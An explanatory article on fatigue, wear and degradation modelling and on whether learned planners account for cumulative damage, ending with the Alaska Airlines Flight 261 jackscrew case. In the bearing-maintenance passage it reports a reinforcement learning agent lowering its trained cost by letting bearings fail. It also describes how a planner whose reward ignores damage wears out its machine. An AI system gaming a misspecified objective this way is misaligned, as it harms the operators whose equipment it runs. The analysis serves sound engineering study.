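# Do learned planners account for slow wear and cumulative physical damage?

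## How parts wear out and how engineers predict it

Degradation is the gradual loss of a part's strength, capacity or accuracy. It happens in nearly every machine, mostly in amounts too small to notice, such as when a gear tooth flexes, a brake pad sheds some dust or a battery cell loses a trace of its capacity. Over months or years the damage adds up until the part fails, and sometimes the machine around it fails too.

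Learned planners control more and more machines. A planner chooses actions by their expected later results, and a learned planner gets its policy, world model or judgement from training rather than hand-written rules. Robot controllers, battery managers and agents built on language models can all be learned planners. Their choices, such as how fast an arm swings or how hard a battery works, affect how quickly the hardware wears out, whether or not the planner represents wear. Engineers have been predicting this kind of damage for about a century, and their methods supply the quantities a planner would have to track.

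### Wear, fatigue, corrosion, battery ageing and overload

The trade magazine Advanced Materials & Processes (2026) lists four primary failure mechanisms: corrosion, erosion or wear, fatigue, and overload. Machines that carry batteries have a fifth, battery degradation.

Wear is the loss of material or function through use, as when surfaces rub together. The tread of a car tyre, for example, gets thinner with every kilometre. Advanced Materials & Processes divides wear into adhesive wear, abrasive wear, erosion and contact stress fatigue, and notes that bearings often wear, sometimes because of grit or poor lubrication.

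Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part at once. A paper clip, for example, survives one bend but snaps after a dozen. Machine parts usually fail under much gentler loads, without visibly bending. The broken surface has a fairly smooth zone where the crack grew gradually and a zone with a different texture where the remaining metal broke all at once. According to Advanced Materials & Processes, the relative size of the two zones gives a general indication of how heavily the part was loaded.

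Corrosion is chemical attack by the surroundings, so a metal part can rust even when it isn't used. Battery ageing is a loss of capacity caused partly by charging and discharging and partly by the passage of time. Overload can break a part that has no earlier damage, as when a chair leg snaps under a heavy person. Slow damage lowers the load a part can bear, however, so a part weakened by fatigue can break under a normal load.

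For a planner, it is useful to separate damage that depends on how the machine is used from damage that depends on its location. Wear and fatigue depend mostly on use, corrosion mostly on location, and battery ageing on both.

### Stress and the number of cycles

To measure fatigue, a laboratory clamps a specimen in a machine that repeatedly loads and unloads it by the same amount until it breaks. The laboratory then repeats the test at other loads. Stress is force divided by area, measured here in megapascals (MPa); 100 MPa is roughly the weight of ten kilograms resting on one square millimetre. The stress-life curve, or S-N curve, plots the size of the stress swing within one cycle (S) against the number of cycles the specimen survives (N).

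On logarithmic axes the middle stretch of this curve is close to a straight line, which means that life follows a power law. Engineers call it Basquin's law:

N = a·S^(−b)

Engineers find the constant a and the exponent b by fitting the test results. If a part with b = 5 lasts 1,000,000 cycles at 100 MPa, it lasts 1,000,000 / 1.2⁵, or about 402,000 cycles, at 120 MPa. At 200 MPa it lasts 1,000,000 / 2⁵, or 31,250 cycles.

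A 20 percent increase in stress therefore shortens a part's life by 60 percent. Small changes in how a machine moves can have that effect. An arm that traces the same path 10 percent faster needs accelerations 21 percent higher, and the stress rises by about as much if most of the load comes from the arm's own inertia.

The exponent varies with the material and the shape of the part. In *Validity of High-cycle Variable Amplitude Lifetime Estimates of Steel Welded Joints*, Deul, Slange and colleagues (2026) compared four design standards for welded steel and found that all four generally use an exponent of 3 for the larger load cycles. With that exponent, doubling the stress divides the life by 8 instead of 32.

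### Counting cycles and adding up damage

Real loads do not come in neat identical cycles. A robot arm lifts a box, jerks, swings and stops, and the stress in its joint traces a jagged line. Rainflow counting, which Tatsuo Endo and M. Matsuishi devised in 1968, turns such a line into a list of whole cycles. It keeps only the turning points, the peaks and valleys, and examines them four in a row. If the swing between the middle two fits inside the swing between the outer two, the middle swing counts as one complete cycle and drops out of the record. The procedure repeats until nothing more drops out. (The name comes from a picture of rain running down the roofs of a pagoda.)

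Suppose the stress climbs from 0 to 150 MPa, dips to 50, climbs to 200 and falls back to 0. Rainflow counting treats the dip as a small interruption of one large climb, so it gives one cycle of 100 MPa and one of 200 MPa. For the part in the example, those two cycles use up 33 millionths of its life. Counting every rise and every fall as half a cycle would miss the full climb from 0 to 200 and give about 24 millionths, which is roughly a quarter too low.

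Adding up those shares of life is the job of Miner's rule. Arvid Palmgren published the idea in the 1920s and Milton Miner formulated it again in 1945:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles the part has gone through at the first stress level, and N₁ is the number it would survive if every cycle were at that level. The other levels follow the same pattern. D is the damage, the share of the part's life already used. It rises from 0 when the part is new to 1 when it fails.

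If the example part has run 400,000 cycles at 100 MPa and 10,000 at 200 MPa, then D = 400,000/1,000,000 + 10,000/31,250 = 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72. The 200 MPa cycles cause 44 percent of the damage, though they are less than 3 percent of the cycles. The sum also assigns a fixed amount of damage to each cycle, one millionth of the part's life at 100 MPa and 32 millionths at 200 MPa, which is the form a planner could most easily use.

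### Where Miner's rule goes wrong

In tests, the order of the loads affects how long a part lasts, but a model that assigns the same damage to every cycle at a given load ignores that order. Hectors and De Waele (2021), in *Cumulative Damage and Life Prediction Models for High-Cycle Fatigue of Metals*, report that parts tend to last longer than predicted when light loads come before heavy ones, and to break sooner than predicted when heavy loads come first. In the test programmes they cite, parts under random loads quite often failed at a tenth of the predicted life or less.

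One of the corrections in their review, by Manson and Halford, shows how large the effect can be. For two load levels in succession it predicts failure when

(n₁/N₁)^α + n₂/N₂ = 1, with α = (N₁/N₂)^0.4

If the example part goes through the 10,000 heavy cycles first, the power α in Manson and Halford's formula is 0.25. The heavy cycles then use 0.75 of the part's life instead of 0.32, and it breaks after about 248,000 of the 400,000 gentle cycles. If the gentle cycles come first, α is 4, they use less than 0.03 of the life, and the part easily survives the heavy cycles. Miner's rule gives 0.72 in either order. Manson and Halford fitted their formula to laboratory tests with two load levels, so the exact figures are not very reliable for a real machine, but the direction of the order effect agrees with the tests that Hectors and De Waele describe.

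Miner's rule is also inaccurate for very small loads. Many steels seem to have a fatigue limit, a stress below which steady cycling never breaks a specimen, and taken literally, the rule assigns no damage to cycles below that limit. That may be right for a new part. But on the theory behind *Cumulative fatigue damage taking the threshold into account* (2002), the limit is the stress below which a crack cannot grow, and it falls as the crack gets longer, so loads that were harmless at first later cause damage.

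Most of the standards allow for this with a second, steeper exponent below the limit, where life still grows as stress falls, but typically with the fifth power instead of the third. Deul and colleagues checked this method against 372 published tests of welded joints under varying loads. The current Eurocode, the European standard for steel structures, uses a deliberately cautious curve that should overestimate the life of about 5 percent of specimens, but it overestimated 13 percent. Nearly all of the excess came from one older set of tests in which an unusually large share of the cycles lay below the limit; without that set, the figure dropped to 1 percent. The results show that the standard method is weakest for small, very frequent loads, which cause a great deal of slow damage. They do not show that bridges are unsafe, because the calculation left out the safety factors that designers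 add.

Fatigue life also varies between nominally identical parts under the same load, which is known as scatter. In *Weibull or Lognormal Distribution to Characterize Fatigue Life Scatter*, Plaskitt, Wynn-Jones and Halfpenny reanalysed classic 1955 tests on 18 nominally identical sheets of aluminium alloy under the same load. The weakest lasted 636,000 cycles and the strongest 2,368,000. Careful testing cannot remove this spread, because cracks start at features of the metal's microscopic grain, and no two specimens match at that scale.

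Estimating a life that very few parts will fail to reach requires extrapolating beyond such data, and the result depends heavily on the statistical distribution used. The life that all but one sheet in 10,000 would reach is about 303,000 cycles under the lognormal distribution, but 86,000 or 510,000 under two versions of the Weibull distribution. Eighteen tests are too few to show which is right. Plaskitt and colleagues found that the lognormal distribution best fitted 371 tests of a landing-gear steel.

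Engineers still use Miner's rule mainly because it needs only a stress-life curve and a count of cycles. Hectors and De Waele review many nonlinear alternatives and conclude that none has been widely accepted. Several need extra material constants, and some have little evidence behind them, including one model from 2019 that is supported by a single experiment. Miner's rule is also roughly right on average. For the two standards that allowed the comparison, Deul and colleagues found an average damage at failure of 1.08 and 1.10, close to the value of 1 that the rule predicts.

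Engineers allow for errors in individual predictions by adding a safety margin. The British standard for steel structures normally permits D to reach 1 but describes 0.5 as more realistic when the loads are uncertain or strongly tensile. *Effective notch stress, random fatigue limit…* (Slange, Deul and colleagues, 2026) models welded joints with a fatigue limit that falls as damage grows. Even with that improvement, it suggests an allowable design damage of only 0.2. A calculated D is therefore better treated as a rough estimate of damage than as a prediction of exactly when a part will fail.

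### Cracks that speed up

Miner's rule treats fatigue as a running total and never looks at the crack itself. Crack-growth equations do. The best known is the Paris rule. Write c for the length of the crack and S for the stress swing, as before:

growth per cycle = k·(S·√(πc))^p

The constants k and p depend on the material. The expression in brackets measures how strongly the crack concentrates stress at its tip. It includes c, so as the crack lengthens, it concentrates more stress and grows faster.

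For example, a crack might start at 1 mm and break the part when it reaches 25 mm. With p = 3 and a constant load, the crack is only 2.8 mm long halfway through the part's life. It is 12.8 mm long after nine tenths of the life, so about half of the growth happens in the last tenth.

"Damage" can therefore mean either the share of life used or the size of the crack. Halfway through its life, the part has D = 0.5 by the first measure, but its crack has grown less than a tenth of the way to failure, and an inspector or a sensor may find nothing alarming. A system that tracked the crack and assumed steady growth would greatly overestimate the part's remaining life.

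*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) notes that metal fatigue often goes unnoticed and can end in fracture with little deformation beforehand. A single heavy load can also slow a crack's growth for a while by leaving a zone of compressed metal at its tip. Miner's rule leaves out this and other interactions between loads.

### Random models of degradation

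Engineers often have no record of the stress on a part and can't see the crack. They have only a health indicator, a number such as vibration level, tread depth or battery capacity that tracks the part's condition. They usually treat the indicator's path over time as partly random. The two main models differ in whether the indicator can reverse direction.

In a Wiener process, the indicator changes over any interval by an average amount, which gives a steady trend, plus a normally distributed error. The error can be negative, so the indicator moves up and down around the trend. In a gamma process, each change is random but never negative, so the indicator cannot fall. *Online Bayesian prediction of remaining useful life for gamma degradation process* (2022) describes the gamma process as the limit of a great many random jumps.

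The physics of the wear can help engineers choose between gamma and Wiener models. *LAST-RAG* (Park and Bae, 2026) matches gamma models to corrosion, cumulative wear and crack growth, which do not reverse. It matches Wiener models to indicators like the vibration of rotating machinery, which rise and fall with load and speed even while the bearing gets steadily worse. A battery that recovers a little capacity after a rest also violates the gamma model's assumption that degradation never reverses. If the damage only increases but the sensor readings fluctuate, a gamma process with a separate term for measurement error can handle it.

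The choice of model family matters because a wrong model can make a prediction look more or less certain than it is, and it is hard to choose correctly from a short record. Park and Bae built a system in which a language model consults a small library of engineering literature before it picks a model family. They tested it on simulated data cut off at 30 percent of the part's life. On a scale where 1 is perfect classification, their system scored 0.983, while the best existing method, which didn't use the literature, scored about 0.59. Simulated data is cleaner than real data, but the gap suggests that early in a part's life, knowing how it degrades helps more than fitting a curve to its record.

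In their basic forms, both models make the trend depend on time alone and leave out what the machine was doing, which limits their use for planning. Clark and colleagues, who recommend a more flexible family of fitted curves for most purposes, describe a study of 36 coating specimens that weathered outdoors in Maryland. In the study's model, degradation accumulated according to each specimen's own history of ultraviolet light, temperature and humidity. The same mathematics would describe damage that a robot causes if the robot's actions replaced the weather in the model.

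### Estimating the life that remains

Remaining useful life is the estimated time or number of load cycles before a part fails. To estimate it, an engineer first chooses a threshold that counts as failure, such as a minimum tread depth. The engineer then fits a model to the wear readings so far, runs it forward many times with different random draws, and records when each run first crosses the threshold. The result is a probability distribution over failure dates, given that the part has survived until now.

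The threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Clark and colleagues warn that different thresholds on the same paths can produce very different distributions of life. In one of their case studies, a Florida road reached the end of its useful life when its roughness hit 180 inches per mile, the level at which it needed maintenance. As each yearly inspection came in, the model combined it with data from other roads, and the range of likely end-of-life dates narrowed.

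Future use matters just as much. By Miner's rule, the example part, at D = 0.72, has either 280,000 gentle cycles or 8,750 heavy ones left, so engineers can't predict how long it will last without knowing what the machine will do next.

Poor data also make wear hard to predict. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial records as noisy and incomplete, with few or no examples of badly degraded parts. Careful operators replace parts before they fail, so the most informative stage of wear goes unrecorded. A model trained only on such data can make physically impossible predictions, such as a crack that heals. One remedy is to build general physical facts into the training, for instance by adding a penalty whenever predicted damage decreases. This helps when data are scarce, though Fink and colleagues caution that such constraints can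 oversimplify the physics.

Proppe and Schuëller, in *Stochastic Analysis of Fatigue Crack Growth*, examined aluminium specimens that all started with a known crack and ran under the same controlled load, an unusually favourable case for prediction. The cracks took an average of 257,164 cycles to reach 49.8 mm, with a standard deviation of 18,310 cycles, or about 7 percent of the average. These results varied far less than those for the 18 sheets from 1955, which began without a crack, so much of the uncertainty in fatigue probably comes from when a crack starts to grow.

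Proppe and Schuëller then fitted the Paris rule to only the early part of each record and predicted the rest. The predicted average life was 29 percent too short with the first tenth of the data, 15 percent with the first quarter, and 9 percent with the first half. They concluded that a good estimate of the average needs at least half the record. The model underestimated the spread between specimens even more, and this error grew with more data, from 62 percent with half the record to 88 percent with all of it.

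## What a planner needs in order to take damage into account

An estimate of damage affects a machine's behavior only if the planner uses it to choose actions. To choose between a fast swing of an arm and a slow one, the planner needs a measure of how good each result is. Its designers provide this measure through a reward, a number the planner receives after each step. A warehouse robot might receive a reward of 1 for every box it moves and -50 for every box it drops.

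In reinforcement learning, a planner learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Some planners also learn a world model, which predicts what happens after a given action. A model-based agent plans or trains inside its world model instead of trying everything on the real machine.

### Late rewards and hidden states

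Most planners give less weight to later rewards. They multiply the value of a result by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay:

value = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) includes an example that resembles a damage problem. One path gives an immediate reward of 10. The other gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in successive steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the gain on the second path is worth 25 and the loss 12.5, so the planner prefers that path, with a net value of 12.5, to the first. With γ = 0.9, the gain is worth 45 and the loss 40.5, for a net value of 4.5, so the planner takes the first path.

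The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), roughly measures how far ahead a planner looks. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) notes that rewards far beyond the horizon hardly count. A longer horizon helps, but *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that every horizon is too short for some task.

Planners also rarely have complete information about the machine. The standard model for this is the partially observable decision process, in which the true state is hidden. The planner works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and sensor reading. Damage fits this model well. For example, no sensor directly measures a crack inside a wing, but the crack makes the wing less stiff, which strain sensors can detect.

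*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) draws on such processes to build a digital twin of a drone, a computer model of one particular aircraft that is updated with sensor data. The twin tracks only a few quantities that matter for decisions, such as loss of stiffness, because the full physical state is too complex to model.

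### Four conditions

To take slow damage into account, a planner has to meet four conditions:

1. It has a damage state, a measured or estimated value for how worn the part is.
2. It links its own actions to changes in that state.
3. Damage costs it something.
4. The late cost reaches the present choice.

A planner that meets any three of these can still wear out its machine.

A planner needs an estimate of the current damage, even if it has everything else. The simulated drone in *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) can fly around obstacles in sharp turns, which load the wing at 3g, or in slower turns at 2g. Its structural model predicts that a 3g turn would probably break the wing once either of two regions has lost more than 40 percent of its stiffness, so the drone changes to 2g turns when the estimated loss passes that level.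 Without the estimate, it couldn't tell a loss of 10 percent from one of 50 percent, and would have to fly slowly all the time or risk breaking the wing. An accurate model of how turns weaken wings and a heavy penalty for crashing wouldn't solve this, and neither would planning further ahead, because the crash would immediately follow the turn.

A planner can use an imperfect estimate of damage. In *Adaptive planning for risk-aware predictive digital twins*, Tezzele, Carr and colleagues (2024) estimated the damage in two regions of a drone's wing from 24 noisy strain readings. The estimate was exactly right for both regions 75.4 percent of the time. All the errors were in the region closer to the wing tip, where noise has more effect.

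A planner that doesn't model how its actions cause damage can detect that its machine is getting worse and still keep taking the actions responsible. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that does one task a day. It gets a reward of 10 if it runs and 8 if it walks, but running wears the motors and lowers all later rewards by a small factor. Many planning methods for changing conditions assume that every change happens regardless of what the planner does. A planner using such a method makes the robot run every day, because running gives the higher reward on any given day.

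If each day of running lowers later earnings by 1 percent, for example, a robot that always walks will have earned more in total after 48 days than one that always runs. But even a worn robot earns 25 percent more on any given day by running than by walking, so a planner that compares only the current day's earnings will always choose to run.

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes passive change, which comes from outside drift, from active change, which the agent causes, and calls a mixture hybrid. Most machines undergo hybrid change, since they corrode over time and wear with use. The two are hard to separate in a record of past operation. If a robot mostly ran and the wear slowed its walking, a simple forecast would predict that its walking will keep getting worse even if it stops running. Chandak and colleagues correct for this by estimating how walking would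 have changed if the robot had walked. Their method needs a record in which the robot walked reasonably often, and it assumes that the way the changes happen stays the same.

A controller can also have a damage state that its actions don't affect. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026), each joint has a health value between 0 and 1 that scales down the commanded motion, and the agent infers this value from recent movements. The value either stays fixed during an episode or drops when the simulation adds damage. An agent trained this way can learn to work with a weak joint but not to keep a joint from weakening.

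Even a planner that predicts damage very well may not avoid it, because damage may not lower its reward. For example, a factory might reward a robot's planner for finished tasks, charge broken parts to another department's budget and replace them overnight. The planner could then predict the date of each failure correctly and still choose the motion that causes the most failures. If a failure stopped the robot for a month, the lost tasks would reduce the planner's reward, and no one would have to add a separate penalty.

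The remaining way to fail is through delay, and here the numbers matter.

### A fast motion and a slow one

A robot arm can work at two speeds. At the fast speed, it completes 1,000 tasks a day, and the part in its joint lasts 402,000 tasks. At the slow speed, it completes 900 tasks a day, and the part lasts 1,000,000 tasks. These lifetimes come from the example part in the previous section at 120 and 100 MPa, with one load cycle per task. Each task earns 1 unit of money, and each failure costs 100,000 units, including a new part.

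At the fast speed, the part fails after 402 days, when the arm has earned 402,000 − 100,000 = 302,000, or about 751 a day. At the slow speed, it fails after 1,111 days, when the arm has earned 900,000, or 810 a day. The slow speed therefore earns about 8 percent more per day.

A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 chooses fast motion. If one step is the time a fast task takes, fast motion gives a reward of 1 per step and slow motion gives 0.9. (Discounting per task would hide the advantage of speed, because each task gives a reward of 1 either way.) The planner's horizon is then 100 steps, or a tenth of a day, while the failure is 402,000 steps away. The planner weights the failure by 0.99 to the power 402,000, which has more than 1,700 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit, so even a penalty of a trillion would not change the choice.

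The discount factor must be about 0.9999983 to give that failure half its full weight. If the planner has to choose one speed permanently, it chooses the slow one once the factor reaches about 0.9999962, which corresponds to an effective horizon of roughly 264 days.

| What the planner maximises | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day, ignoring failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Long-run income per day | 751 | 810 |
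| Discounted income, factor 0.99 | 100 | 90 |
| Discounted income, factor 0.9999983 | 486,000 | 512,000 |
| Discounted income, factor 0.99, with a damage price | 75 | 81 |

A discount factor as high as 0.9999983 makes learning difficult. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a factor below 1 gives strong guarantees that standard methods converge on the right values. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by γ, the discount factor, or less. At 0.9999983, the error is guaranteed to halve only after about 400,000 rounds. A planner that learns from experience also has to experience failures, each of which takes more than a year of fast work to occur.

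A planner could also maximise average reward instead of discounted reward, which would let it compare 751 with 810 directly. Chandak and colleagues warn that such methods assume the planner can always return to every state. This assumption is reasonable if replacing a part restores the arm to its original condition, but not if the whole machine ages permanently.

### Charging for damage as it happens

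A damage price charges each action, when it is taken, for the share of the part's life it uses up. A fast task uses 1/402,000 of the part's life, so its price is 100,000/402,000, or 0.249. A slow task's price is 0.1. After these charges, fast motion earns 0.751 × 1,000 = 751 a day and slow motion earns 0.9 × 900 = 810, the same as their long-run incomes. The planner can therefore find the better speed from a single task, and it chooses slow even with a discount factor of 0.99. The damage price replaces the charge for failure, because a planner with a long horizon would otherwise count the same damage twice.

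The estimated cost of a failure does not have to be very accurate. Slow motion is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than about 63,000, so the true cost could be more than a third below the estimate of 100,000 without changing the decision. This tolerance is useful because predicted lifetimes are often badly wrong, as the previous section showed.

Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, provide some evidence that frequent penalties can replace a long horizon. They simulated a motor with a shaft that wore out after 3.4 seconds at full power, and wanted it to last 9 seconds. At each step, which lasted a hundredth of a second, the learner received a penalty that grew with the gap between the shaft's predicted remaining life and the desired one. The discount factor was only 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps,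 so a single penalty 900 steps away would have had almost no weight. After about 1,500 practice runs, the learned controller made the shaft last roughly 9 seconds. The simulation was very simple, and the learner had direct access to the wear.

Under Miner's rule, the wear penalty per task in the arm example is the same for a new part and a worn one. The planner can therefore make the right choice without its own damage state, as long as someone has calculated the penalty. It needs a damage state when the best action depends on the part's condition, for instance when some joints are more worn than others.

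In *RUL-Aware RRT*, Li, Zeng and Li (2026) tested a planner on a simulated six-joint arm. The planner looks for short paths but adds a penalty for moving each joint, which grows as the joint's remaining life falls. If one joint has 100 units of life left and the other five have 1,000 each, the formula increases the weight on moving the weak joint by about 5 percent and on moving a healthy one by 0.02 percent.

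The size of the wear penalty matters. When all six joints started healthy, the penalty was only about 0.1 percent of the path cost. After 80 tasks, the weakest joint had 733 units of life left, compared with 704 under the ordinary planner, a gain of 4.1 percent. With two other assumed wear curves, the gains were 1.7 and 0.5 percent. The penalty may be too small to explain even these gains, which could also come from the new planner's different measure of path length or from the random sampling of paths in both planners. The simulation also measures wear only by the angle a joint has turned, regardless of load.

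### When a short horizon is enough

When the effects of damage appear late, a planner needs a long horizon or a penalty for damage only if it has to act early to avoid them. If a cheap repair just before failure would undo the damage, the planner can ignore the problem until then.

*Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) compared planners that scheduled maintenance for six bearings, using data from real bearings run until they failed. One crew could service one bearing per step, at a cost of 25. A planner that searched only 20 steps ahead, under a strict rule against failures, avoided all of them at a total cost of 49,176. A reinforcement learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99 received each bearing's remaining life as an input and a penalty of 10,000 for each failure. An average of 5.7 of the six bearings still failed, at a total cost of 66,856. Raising the discount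 factor to 0.999 reduced the average only to 5.3 failures.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the bearings failed too far beyond the agent's horizon, though they call this explanation heuristic and list others, including the way the agent explored. Discounting alone probably can't explain the result. One step before a failure, the discounted penalty is 9,900, while a service costs 25 and the extra running costs come to at most 100. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that had learned those values correctly would have serviced the bearing at the last moment, so it's more likely that this agent failed to learn them.

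At lower penalties, the problem was how the cost was defined. Each step added 1 for every working bearing and nothing for a failed one, and lost production was not counted. Letting all six bearings fail cost 7,534 plus six penalties, which is cheaper than the schedule without failures as long as the penalty is below about 6,900. In four of the five settings that Lee and colleagues tested, the agent therefore lowered the cost it was trained to minimize by neglecting the bearings.

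### Does AI assume that hardware never ages?

A broader complaint about autonomous machines is that their AI is typically designed as if the hardware stays in its original condition. Batteries, sensors, processors and memory all deteriorate, so the machine becomes less and less like the one its software was designed for. On this view, a mission can fail through accumulated degradation even if no single part breaks. In terms of the four conditions, most systems would lack a damage state.

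Good evidence supports this as a description of common practice. Chandak and colleagues note that methods for sequential decisions usually assume that the underlying process does not change. Li and colleagues report that work on robot health mostly stops at monitoring and maintenance scheduling, and that motion-planning software seldom uses its results.

Some learned planners do take damage into account. In 2020, Jha and colleagues included remaining life in a learner's reward. Tezzele and colleagues built a planner that meets all four conditions. It estimates wing damage from sensors, learns during the flight how often fast and gentle manoeuvres cause damage, and penalises structural failure far more than lost time. The simulated mission lasts only 40 steps, so the penalty for failure is never more than 40 steps away. In one test, a fast manoeuvre carried a penalty of 10 and a 10 percent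 chance of causing damage, while a gentle one carried a penalty of 25 and a 3 percent chance. The planner updated its estimates as it flew, and its total penalty for the mission was 22 percent lower than it had first predicted.

*A Health Aware Control Design for Extending the Remaining Useful Life* (Käki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes another counterexample, a controller for a hydraulic actuator whose pump leaks more as it wears. The controller estimates the hidden leakage from flow, pressure and speed, and reduces the load on the pump when its predicted remaining life is too short for the mission. In simulation the pump lasted 1,327 seconds instead of 1,292, a gain of 2.75 percent, and the extra position error mostly stayed below 5 centimetres.

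These counterexamples show that engineers can build planners that account for wear, but they provide little evidence about machines in service. The researchers all tested their planners in simulation, with simplified or artificially fast wear. Käki and colleagues fitted their wear model to data from a real pump, but the data covered only about three hours, and the pump ran at a constant speed on deliberately contaminated oil. The complaint is therefore a fair description of usual practice, but it doesn't show that learned planners can't handle ageing hardware.

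### Leaving wear to maintenance

In some cases, a factory's existing maintenance staff and monitoring systems can deal with wear without the planner. If a part corrodes at the same rate whatever the machine does, for example, the planner can't slow the damage, and scheduled inspections are the right answer. The planner may still need to know the part's condition so that it doesn't plan actions that would overload the part.

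Maintenance can also be enough when the planner causes the wear, provided replacement is cheap and comes in time. Suppose the staff can replace the arm's part for 10,000 before it breaks, and do so at D = 0.5 to be safe. Fast motion then earns about 950 a day and slow motion 882, so a planner that ignores wear and runs fast makes the right choice.

That changes when replacement is expensive or has to wait. *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems* (Drent, Drent and Arts, 2023) explains that last-minute repairs are often impossible because arranging crews and equipment takes time, especially for offshore wind farms. Shutting down a whole system for each worn component is also costly, so companies tend to set maintenance dates well in advance. Between those dates, the only way to prevent a failure is to run the machine more gently.

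Many machines wear faster at higher speeds, including wind turbine gearboxes, cutting tools and conveyor belts, yet Drent and colleagues note that maintenance research commonly treats deterioration as outside the operator's influence. In their model, the best policy slows production when the machine is close to failure and speeds it up when a maintenance date is near. Across a wide range of simulated settings, adjusting production to the machine's condition raised profits by an average of 50 percent over the best fixed rate. Choosing the production policy and the maintenance interval together earned 21 percent more than choosing them one after the other. This is a direct estimate, from a model rather than factory accounts, of what a company loses by treating wear as a separate problem.

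A separate layer of software can still take damage into account if it can change what the machine does. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the main controller of a hydroelectric pump and adds a learned layer that adjusts its commands. This substantially reduces wear, with a modest, bounded loss of accuracy in following the target. Käki and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, where a supervisory layer makes an ordinary controller gentler as the pump wears.

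Such a layer can fail if the operator or planner above it compensates for its effect. Käki and colleagues warn that a human operator may notice the weaker response and give larger commands, which could cancel the gain in pump life. A learned planner rewarded only for speed or accuracy could easily learn to do the same. Including the damage penalty in that planner's reward would remove the incentive.

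## Two aircraft accidents caused by slow damage

People also plan around slow damage, and accident investigators sometimes reconstruct in detail what those people knew and decided. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in January 2000 after a nut in its tail wore through, and UPS Airlines Flight 2976 crashed in November 2025 after fatigue cracks formed in an engine mount. In both cases the planners were mechanics, maintenance managers, manufacturers and regulators, and someone had noticed the problem years earlier.

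### How the jackscrew of Flight 261 wore out

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 flying from Mexico to San Francisco dived into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on top of the tail fin. The stabilizer tilts to keep the nose at the right angle. Two hinges hold it at the back, and a single screw, the jackscrew, holds it at the front. Electric motors turn the jackscrew inside a nut in the fin, moving the screw and the front of the stabilizer up or down.

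According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the screw is hardened steel and the nut is a softer aluminium-bronze, so almost all the wear happens in the nut. The nut has two separate spiral threads, a design Boeing regarded as a safeguard because one thread could carry the load if the other failed. But both threads carry load on every flight and wear at the same time, so the second gives no protection against wear.

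Mechanics measure the wear through end play, the distance the screw can shift up and down inside the nut. A new assembly has 0.003 to 0.010 inch of end play. The manufacturer, Douglas, expected about 0.001 inch of wear per 1,000 flight hours and at first planned no inspections. The DC-9 was an older model with the same mechanism, and soon after it entered service, airlines reported six assemblies that were wearing roughly six or seven times as fast as expected. Douglas then introduced an end play check and required airlines to replace the part if end play exceeded 0.040 inch, or about 1 millimetre. At that limit about a fifth of the thread's thickness is gone, and a Boeing manager testified that the assembly is still ten times stronger than the maximum design load requires.

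On Flight 261, about 90 percent of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away before the rest sheared off. The screw jammed during the climb. When the pilots ran the trim motor, the screw came free and then pulled up through the nut. Investigators found no working grease where the screw meets the nut, and only old, dried grease in the passage that should have supplied it. In laboratory tests, the bronze wore about ten times as fast without grease. The mechanic who last greased the assembly, four months before the crash, said the job took about an hour, while Boeing estimated more than four hours. Even four months without grease couldn't account for all the wear, so the NTSB concluded that mechanics had also missed or improperly done at least one earlier greasing.

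An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, testified that safety analyses done during design did not treat wear as a way for a part to fail, because there was no data for calculating a failure rate. Safety therefore depended on regular greasing and on checks that would catch a badly worn nut in time.

### How the maintenance intervals grew

Douglas originally specified greasing every 300 to 350 flight hours, and its first maintenance plans for airlines allowed 600 to 900. Alaska Airlines started within that range, briefly greased more often, and then extended the interval far beyond 900 hours.

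| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between end play checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

Some of the figures are approximate because Alaska had switched to calendar intervals, with 26 and later 30 months between end play checks and, from 1996, eight months between greasings. But threads wear with use, and the airline was flying its aircraft more hours each month. The manufacturer also allowed 30 months between end play checks, but capped the interval at 7,000 or 7,200 flight hours. Alaska had no such cap, and the NTSB calculated that with one, mechanics would have checked the nut at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

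Several of these extensions happened without anyone considering the jackscrew. From 1988, mechanics greased it at every eighth "A check", a routine inspection. When the airline lengthened the interval between A checks from 125 to 150 and then 200 hours, the greasing interval automatically rose from 1,000 to 1,200 and then 1,600 hours. Mechanics did the end play check at every second "C check", a larger inspection, so its interval also grew when the airline lengthened the time between C checks.

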